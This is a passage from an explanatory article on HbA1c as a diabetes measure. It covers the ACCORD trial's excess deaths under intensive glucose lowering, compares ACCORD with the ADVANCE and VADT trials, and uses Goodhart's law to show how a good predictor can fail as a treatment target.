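which gives 154 mg/dL for an HbA1c of 7.0%. The line accounts for 84% of the variation in average glucose, so people with the same HbA1c can still differ. One reason is that red cells live longer in some people than in others and have more time to collect glucose. Weykamp points out that a result of 43 mmol/mol (6.1%) implies a high risk of diabetes in someone with short-lived red cells and a low risk in someone with long-lived ones. A more accurate assay would not remove this difference.

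### Aiming for a normal value

People with type 2 diabetes, the more common kind, are also more likely to have heart attacks and die early if their HbA1c is high. In observational studies, each extra percentage point of HbA1c was associated with an 18% higher risk of cardiovascular events and a 12 to 14% higher risk of death. It seemed reasonable to expect that lowering HbA1c to normal would save lives.

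Gerstein, Miller and colleagues (2008) tested this in the ACCORD trial, reported in *Effects of Intensive Glucose Lowering in Type 2 Diabetes*. They randomly assigned 10,251 patients with a median HbA1c of 8.1% to a target below 6.0% or between 7.0% and 7.9%. The patients averaged 62 years old, and all had cardiovascular disease or a raised risk of it. Within a year, the median had fallen to 6.4% in the intensive group and 7.5% in the standard group.

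| Outcome | Intensive | Standard | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death | 352 patients | 371 patients | 0.90 (0.78 to 1.04) |
| Non-fatal heart attack | 3.6% | 4.6% | 0.76 (0.62 to 0.92) |
| Cardiovascular death | 2.6% | 1.8% | 1.35 (1.04 to 1.76) |
| Death from any cause | 257 patients | 203 patients | 1.22 (1.01 to 1.46) |

A hazard ratio of 1.22 means that, at any given time, patients in the intensive group were dying at a 22% higher rate. There was about one extra death for every 95 patients treated for 3.5 years. The trial's sponsor stopped the intensive treatment 17 months early.

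If the earlier association had described the effect of treatment, a gap of 1.1 points in HbA1c should have reduced deaths by about 12 or 13%. The groups were almost equal in size, so with 203 deaths in the standard group, we would expect about 177 in the intensive group, about 80 fewer than the 257 that occurred.

Chance may account for some of the increase in deaths. The lower end of the interval is barely above 1, and Gerstein and colleagues ran 15 tests of secondary outcomes and subgroups. If those tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive was 54%. But the interval excludes any reduction in deaths, including the one the earlier studies would have predicted.

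### Why did more patients die?

Hypoglycaemia is an obvious possible cause. Episodes that needed medical help occurred at a rate of 3.1% a year in the intensive group and 1.0% in the standard group. However, the committee that reviewed the deaths judged only one in each group to be probably related to hypoglycaemia. It may have missed some, because low blood sugar can contribute to a fatal heart problem without leaving a trace. For this reason, *Search for the glycated hemoglobin target minimizing mortality among people*, an analysis of a later trial, still considers hypoglycaemia a possible cause.

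The drugs could also have done harm. The intensive group took more drugs of every class, often in combination, and gained 3.5 kg on average in three years, compared with 0.4 kg in the other group. Early analyses of single drugs, including rosiglitazone, did not explain the deaths, but an interaction between several drugs at high doses would be hard to detect. Lowering HbA1c too quickly is another possible cause. It fell by about 1.4 percentage points in the first four months in the intensive group and 0.6 in the other. An HbA1c as low as 6.4% might also be dangerous in itself for such patients.

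*Glucose control and cardiovascular outcomes* compares ACCORD with two similar trials.

| Trial | Patients | Median HbA1c, intensive and standard | Severe hypoglycaemia, intensive and standard | Deaths with intensive treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACCORD | 10,251 | 6.4% and 7.5% | 16.2% and 5.1% | 22% higher |
| ADVANCE | 11,140 | 6.4% and 7.0% | 2.7% and 1.0% | 7% lower (not significant) |
| VADT | 1,791 | 6.9% and 8.4% | 21.1% and 9.9% | 6.5% higher (not significant) |

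Patients in ADVANCE also reached 6.4%, but without a clear change in deaths, which counts against the low value itself having caused the excess deaths in ACCORD. However, they started from 7.2%, so they needed a smaller reduction and presumably less treatment. VADT had even more severe hypoglycaemia than ACCORD and no clear excess of deaths, but it was too small to rule one out.

Some researchers dispute that intensive treatment was harmful. *Protective effect of intensive glucose lowering therapy on all-cause mortality* re-analyses ACCORD, adjusting for patients who switched treatment, and reports that intensive treatment reduced deaths. That result depends on modelling assumptions that a plain comparison of the randomised groups does not need. MDedge's review of the trial finds that neither hypoglycaemia nor any particular drug clearly explains the excess deaths, which seems the fairest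 reading.

### A good predictor can be a bad target

The British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. Goodhart's law now usually means that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. That version is too sweeping for HbA1c, since patients in the DCCT who aimed for near-normal blood sugar did much better as a result. The name also covers two quite different problems.

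One problem arises just from picking the best results. Suppose patients' true values average 8.0% with a standard deviation of 1.0 point, and measurement errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. True differences then make up 1 / (1 + 0.25), or 80%, of the variance in the readings. A patient who reads 6.0%, two points below average, probably has a true value nearer 8.0 − 0.8 × 2 = 6.4%. Selecting the patients with the lowest readings will therefore include some whose readings are low because of measurement error. The measure still works in this case, because patients with lower readings do have lower true values on average, and the selection has not changed anyone's health.

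Testing the selected patients again corrects for errors that vary from one test to the next, but not for a short red-cell lifespan, which will lower the second result as well. For patients with short-lived red cells, a doctor needs a different measure, such as direct glucose monitoring.

The other problem arises when an intervention changes the measure but not the thing it stands for. A recent blood transfusion can lower a patient's HbA1c without improving her blood sugar, because it replaces some of her haemoglobin with a donor's. The low value is a correct measurement, and even the IFCC's reference method would give one, because a smaller share of the haemoglobin in her blood has glucose attached.

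Health authorities sometimes judge clinics by the share of patients whose glycated haemoglobin is below a set value, so a clinic can improve its figures by concentrating on patients just above that value. If the value is 7%, a clinic gets credit for lowering one patient's level from 7.1% to 6.9%, which reduces her average glucose by about 6 mg/dL, but not for lowering another's from 10% to 8%, which reduces his by about 57 mg/dL and probably does him far more good.

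In ACCORD, HbA1c probably remained a sound measure of blood sugar, since the drugs do lower blood sugar, but lowering HbA1c did not lengthen patients' lives. In observational studies, many patients with an HbA1c of 6.4% have mild diabetes. The patients in ACCORD started at around 8.1% and reached 6.4% with more drugs and more hypoglycaemia, so a value of 6.4% no longer indicated the same risk of death. HbA1c was therefore not a valid surrogate endpoint for survival under that treatment, even if it had predicted survival well before.

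To validate a target, researchers have to change the measured value and count the outcomes, and the result applies to the patients, treatments and range of values they studied. The DCCT supports using insulin to lower HbA1c from about 9% to about 7% in type 1 diabetes, to protect the eyes, kidneys and nerves. Doctors could not have used it to decide whether to lower HbA1c from 7.5% to 6.4% in a 62-year-old with type 2 diabetes and heart disease.
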